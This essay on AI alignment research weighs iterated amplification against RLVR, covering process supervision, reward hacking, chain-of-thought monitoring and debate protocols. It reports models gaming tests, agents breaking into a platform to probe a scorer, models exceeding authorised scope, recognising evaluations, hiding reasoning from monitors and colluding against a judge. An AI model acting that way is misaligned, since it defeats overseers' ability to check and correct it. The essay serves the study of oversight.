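Christiano proposed iterated amplification as a way to make AI safe, and wanted it to match other training methods so that developers could use it without being at a disadvantage. Like amplification, RLVR repeatedly finds better answers and trains the model on them, but it lacks most of what was supposed to make the resulting model trustworthy.

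### The argument for trusting the result

The safety argument works by induction. Suppose people trust a model to answer simple questions about buses and trains. A city planner uses many copies of it to choose between two transit systems, and a developer then trains a new model to reach the same conclusions on its own. If people can trust the new model as much as the old one, copies of it can help with harder questions in the next round.

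This works only if people endorse how the planner decides. She splits the question as she thinks best and weighs the options by her own values. Anyone who would be happy to let her decide this way has a reason to accept a model that reproduces her decisions.

The group that trains the new model also has to be more capable than the new model. Distillation usually loses some capability, so this should hold as long as the copies in the group work better together than alone. The group can then recognise a misleading answer, because it understands the question at least as well as the model does. A weaker overseer would often have to accept the answer without being able to check it.

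Finally, training must never reward a result that nobody understands. If a strange timetable does well in a simulation, the planner doesn't recommend it until she and the copies have worked out why. It might do well only because the simulation leaves out passengers who miss their connections.

Even with all of this in place, two networks can give the same answers to every training question and different answers to a new one. People may therefore endorse every question and answer in the tree without understanding the network trained to replace the tree.

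### Rewarding steps or results

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought describe a spectrum of ways to train AI systems. With outcome supervision, a developer optimises the whole system for its final results. With process supervision, people divide a task into steps they understand and supervise those steps directly. The James Webb Space Telescope is one of their examples of trust based on process. Engineers expected it to work without having seen similar telescopes succeed, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

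A developer could train an AI business adviser with outcome supervision or process supervision. Under outcome supervision, the adviser would learn to make the hiring and product-launch decisions that later earned the most money. Under process supervision, it would learn to imitate decisions that looked good in advance to a supervisor who examined them with AI tools. In a mixed version, the adviser would propose several decisions that looked equally good in advance, and the one with the highest predicted long-term profit would be chosen. Amplification is closer to process supervision, while RLVR is closer to outcome supervision.

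Stuhlmüller and Byun prefer process supervision partly because outcomes are often unavailable. For example, nobody can wait 30 years to reward a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects. They also prefer it for safety, because any measure of success is a proxy for what people want, and a capable enough system may find it easier to tamper with the measurement than to do the job. They call process supervision safe "by construction" because people have a reason, before they see any results, to expect each part to do its job.

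They also expected strong pressure to optimise for outcomes. A company can start with components that each have a clear role, then adjust them all together to improve the whole system's measured performance. This raises performance, but the components stop making sense separately. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has a component that looks like a model of the world. DeepMind trained all the components together to earn rewards, so this one need not represent anything a person would recognise.

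Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that an advanced process-based system would protect itself from such changes by having one component review each proposal and reject those that blurred the roles. A commenter doubted that companies would keep a reviewer that reduced performance, and thought modular systems were more likely to win on price. For example, a company building a robotic arm could buy a general vision network instead of training its own.

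"Supervise Process, not Outcomes" (2022) left open whether process supervision or outcome supervision would prevail. Outcome supervision has since advanced a great deal in mathematics and code, where results are easy to check. It has made much less difference to long-range forecasting and policy, the subjects for which the 2022 piece recommended process supervision most strongly.

### What a checker leaves out

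RLVR doesn't require people to endorse the model's reasoning. A program that checks for the answer 204 accepts it regardless of the reasoning that produced it, and DeepSeek considered this freedom an advantage. The base model learned from human text, so its early solutions look fairly human, but the reward doesn't keep them that way.

RLVR also rewards results that nobody understands, and how much this matters depends on how complete the check is. A proof assistant accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, so an accepted proof is valid even if nobody can follow it. Software tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive, so a program can pass all of them and still give wrong results on other inputs.

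In RLVR, the checker isn't more capable than the model. A set of tests can't detect a trick that its author didn't foresee. The method relies on answers being easier to check than to find, and that advantage stops helping once the model finds wrong answers that pass the check.

Hard problems can make this worse. Suppose a model never solves a certain programming task, but 2 percent of its attempts pass the tests without doing the job. About 28 percent of groups of sixteen attempts will then contain at least one of these false passes. If a group contains exactly one, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87 and makes the fifteen honest attempts less likely. In groups with no passes, every attempt gets an advantage of zero, so the task only reinforces the trick.

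*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports that ordinary task feedback can reinforce violations even when the task states the requirements and nobody is attacking the model. The model can do more genuine work at the same time, so better performance doesn't show that violations are becoming rarer. In earlier experiments cited in the paper, models wrote the expected test results directly into their code or learned harmful actions because these earned reward. In some experiments, reward hacking generalised to broader misalignment. This is the most worrying finding for alignment, because repairing the tests for one kind of task might not undo the damage. But each experiment used particular tasks, so it is hard to know how often the same thing happens in ordinary training.

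*Shortcuts and Boundaries* proposes a remedy that still relies on automated checking. A developer would generate many varied tasks in which the reward conflicts with a stated boundary, then train the model on consequences that a program can verify. This could teach a model to stay within many kinds of boundary, but it can't directly teach boundaries that no program can check, such as a duty not to mislead a customer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers need defences throughout training.

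In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Training on scores could plausibly produce such behaviour, though one incident can't establish which part of the training was responsible.

OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These results are some evidence that other parts of training can counteract the bad effects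 of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models.

The company ran these tests itself, and it warns that finding no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. One difficulty is that models sometimes recognise when they are being evaluated. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, while it works to meet its safety standards.

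### Reading the model's reasoning

If people can't endorse a model's reasoning in advance, they may still be able to read it afterwards. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a monitor, often another model, can check it for signs of cheating. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, so a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that omits it.

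A reasoning model replaces only part of what amplification was meant to provide. In Christiano's tree of model copies, a copy can use another copy's work only through the text it receives. A reasoning model does some of its work in text and some inside the network, where a monitor that reads only the text can't see it.

In a 2025 position paper, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his co-authors asked developers to measure and report monitorability. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), developers file this information with the EU's AI Office under the European Union's code of practice. Safety researchers quickly began arguing about Astra, which appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text.

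OpenAI had itself reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly in tests where the model was instructed to avoid detection. It attributes some of the decline to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks. Astra still appears to have trouble concealing the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, and OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text.

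Monitoring therefore works best when a model can't do a task without writing down its reasoning. This is reassuring for now, because a very harmful plan would probably be complex. But a more capable model can do a given task with less written reasoning, so a plan that is complex for Astra may be simple for a later model.

Training can also make written reasoning misleading. If the reward depends on the reasoning, the model may learn to write whatever the grader likes and omit the rest. OpenAI accidentally created this risk by letting grader models see the reasoning of some recent models during reinforcement learning. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research examines the evidence that this didn't damage monitorability and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

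The same risk creates a conflict between process supervision and monitoring. Rewarding steps that look sound makes the written steps less useful as evidence of what the model is doing. Leaving the steps ungraded keeps them useful as evidence, but then the reward has to come from the final result.

OpenAI is now trying to establish safety by collecting evidence about finished models and training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that six people from one of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months at OpenAI assessing whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers and whether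 anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. He welcomes this, but says the assessors have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Such checks can find problems that a theoretical argument would miss, including problems in the distilled network. But the argument for amplification was supposed to give people a reason to trust a model on questions where they couldn't recognise a failure, and these checks can't provide that.

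### If amplification can't supply the capability

One response is that the alignment plan has failed along with the capability plan. If copies of a model trained on human text can't match a model trained with RLVR, a company that relies on amplification will fall behind, and few people will use its safer model. This is a very serious objection to a plan to build the most capable models by amplification alone.

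*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written about three months after OpenAI first described o1, describes what supporters of this response think developers have given up. Its author had hoped companies would keep relying on pure language modelling for their models' abilities. The author accepts systems that call many copies of a language model, which would allow an amplification step, but objects to using reinforcement learning to make the underlying model much more capable.

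OpenAI had chosen the other path well before then. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. He says this training unlocked pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. The essay's opening part is headed "Intellect we don't fully understand", which fairly describes what the rule against unexplained rewards was meant to prevent.

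But a failure of capability rules out the alignment plan only if the overseers must be able to do everything the model can. They must when the model learns by copying their answers, since they can't demonstrate a proof they can't find, but not when they only judge the model's work, which is often easier than doing it.

### If amplification has to wait

A more hopeful response is to wait for better models. Song and colleagues found that models pretrained with more compute gained more from filtering their own answers to math problems, so a future model might be good enough to start the loop.

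The induction behind amplification has to begin with a model that people already trust, but developers now use RLVR to teach much of the reasoning that amplification would need. Copies of a model trained this way might work very well together. If every copy tends to satisfy the test instead of doing the task, though, the group will tend to do so too, and distillation will pass that tendency on to the next model.

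A developer could avoid this by starting from a larger base model and using only human examples to teach it to divide up problems. That model would be easier to trust but probably weaker. So waiting makes sense for someone who expects pretraining alone to produce a good enough reasoner, but much less sense for someone who expects the improvement to come from RLVR.

Waiting also risks leaving process supervision unready when developers want it. Stuhlmüller and Byun predicted that trouble with early advanced systems would make its advantages obvious, and that people would then switch to it for the most important uses if the method was ready. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 because of safety concerns. A company in that position might want a safer way to train its models, but is unlikely to develop one from scratch during a pause.

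### Judging work that no checker covers

Amplification could also continue in a smaller role. Developers would still use RLVR wherever they had a checker, and amplified judgement to reward everything else. DeepSeek's proof verifier and the rubrics used in medicine are early steps towards this. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is a more ambitious version in which two models argue about an answer and a person decides which is right.

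*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a company's software. A second model, acting as the critic, flags one function as returning the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the calculation to defend its code, and the critic disputes a single step that uses a software library. Eventually the whole disagreement depends on which version of the library the company has installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

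Because of this narrowing, the judge can be much less capable than the debaters, as long as the critic can find the mistake. If an answer depends on a million steps and each round halves the part in dispute, 20 rounds are enough to reach a single step, and the judge examines only that step.

A dishonest debater can take advantage of that condition. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, but the debater claims that it is prime. He divides the range where its smaller factor would have to lie into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. The critic can use a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, so she knows that one of the ten claims must be false. But she would have to factor the number to know which one, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If she guesses an interval each round and the debater divides it into ten again, her chance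 of guessing correctly in all of the first six rounds is one in a million.

This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unprompted in earlier debate experiments. One solution, from 2023, makes the debater write out the whole argument in enough detail for people to judge any part of it. That works in theory, but the full argument may be enormous, so it loses the benefit of narrowing the dispute.

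Prover-estimator debate removes the need to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only says how likely they are to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right. Her reward is proportional to

a · (z − p)

where p is Bob's probability and a is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In the last round, a person decides whether the claim is true (z = 1) or false (z = 0). In earlier rounds, z comes from the probabilities Bob gives at the next level down, so Alice can profit whenever his estimates are inconsistent in a way she can predict.

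In the example of the large number, Bob can give each of the ten intervals a 90 percent chance of containing no factor. If Alice picks one blindly and calls his estimate too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Bob can still reject her conclusion, because he can say that the ten claims can't all be true together. Alice could gain on average only if she were better than Bob at telling the intervals apart. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, Bob can keep her from gaining much this way without using vastly more computation than she does.

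A dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a true argument. If a conclusion needs all ten subclaims, he can insist that exactly one of them is false and that nobody knows which. Each of his probabilities is then off by only 0.1, but the conclusion falls from certain to impossible. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore covers only stable arguments, which satisfy

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

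whenever each subclaim's probability is off by at most ε. The constant ρ measures how fragile the argument is, and for ten subclaims that must all hold it is 10. Now suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn that majority, Bob would have to cast doubt on a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is only 4, however many studies there are. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true conclusion, the method rejects it.

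This restriction fits the smaller role for amplification fairly well. Arguments that fail if any step fails are common in mathematics and programming, where proof assistants and tests can often check them. A choice between two transit systems, by contrast, depends on a lot of uncertain evidence, and a good case for one of them shouldn't fail because a single survey was wrong.

The theoretical bounds are unfavorable, however. An honest Alice is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ at 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096. Bob's errors must be smaller still, and the bound on his computation grows with the inverse square of his allowed error, which multiplies the bound by about 17 million. The bound also contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

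These are upper limits from a proof, and trained models might need far less. In an earlier preprint of the proof, the definition of stability made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 revision corrects this. Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim she relies on, so debate can't establish anything that neither model can support.

### How far behind the judge can be

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. They rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale, which chess players also use, and gave each model separate ratings for how well it played as overseer and as opponent. An overseer with rating E_G beats an opponent with rating E_H with probability

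1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

so an overseer that is 400 points behind in a game wins it about once in eleven tries.

The table gives their estimates of how often oversight succeeds when the strongest model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, where the first overseer supervises a slightly stronger model, that model supervises the next, and so on.

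| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players must identify a hidden opponent by talking | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50 percent of the time. A chain also succeeds only if every step does, and amplification's safety argument has the same weakness, because one untrustworthy round makes all the later ones untrustworthy.

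The trends are more encouraging than the totals. In most of the debate experiments, stronger judges were right more often, while stronger debaters were no better at winning. This suggests that giving the judge more help, as amplification would, is worthwhile. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, but stronger attackers mainly got better at writing working flaws and were no better at getting them past the overseer.

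Engels and colleagues used a simple three-round debate, without the recursive narrowing that is supposed to let a weak judge handle a very long argument. They told models to behave deceptively instead of training them to, and they calculated the results for chains from measurements of single steps. Their results give reason to worry about simple debate with an unaided judge, but they don't show how well an amplified judge or prover-estimator debate would do.

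Training would also be a harder test of the judge than these games were, because a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with rubrics. The judge can be less capable than the model, but its mistakes have to be hard for the model to find and exploit.

Even with a very good judge, debate would restore only part of the original safety argument. It could restore the rule against unexplained rewards, because an answer would earn credit only if a model could defend it against objections, down to a claim that a person can check. The model would still learn whatever reasoning wins, and nobody would have endorsed that reasoning in advance. Debate might be enough to train a useful adviser on transit systems, but it wouldn't show that the adviser reasons as people would want when nobody is questioning it.

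It also depends on the debaters really opposing each other. Engels and colleagues note that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge, which their study did not cover. Opposite rewards discourage this, since one debater's gain is the other's loss. But developers would probably use two copies of the same model, and a debater can't point out a mistake it shares with its opponent.
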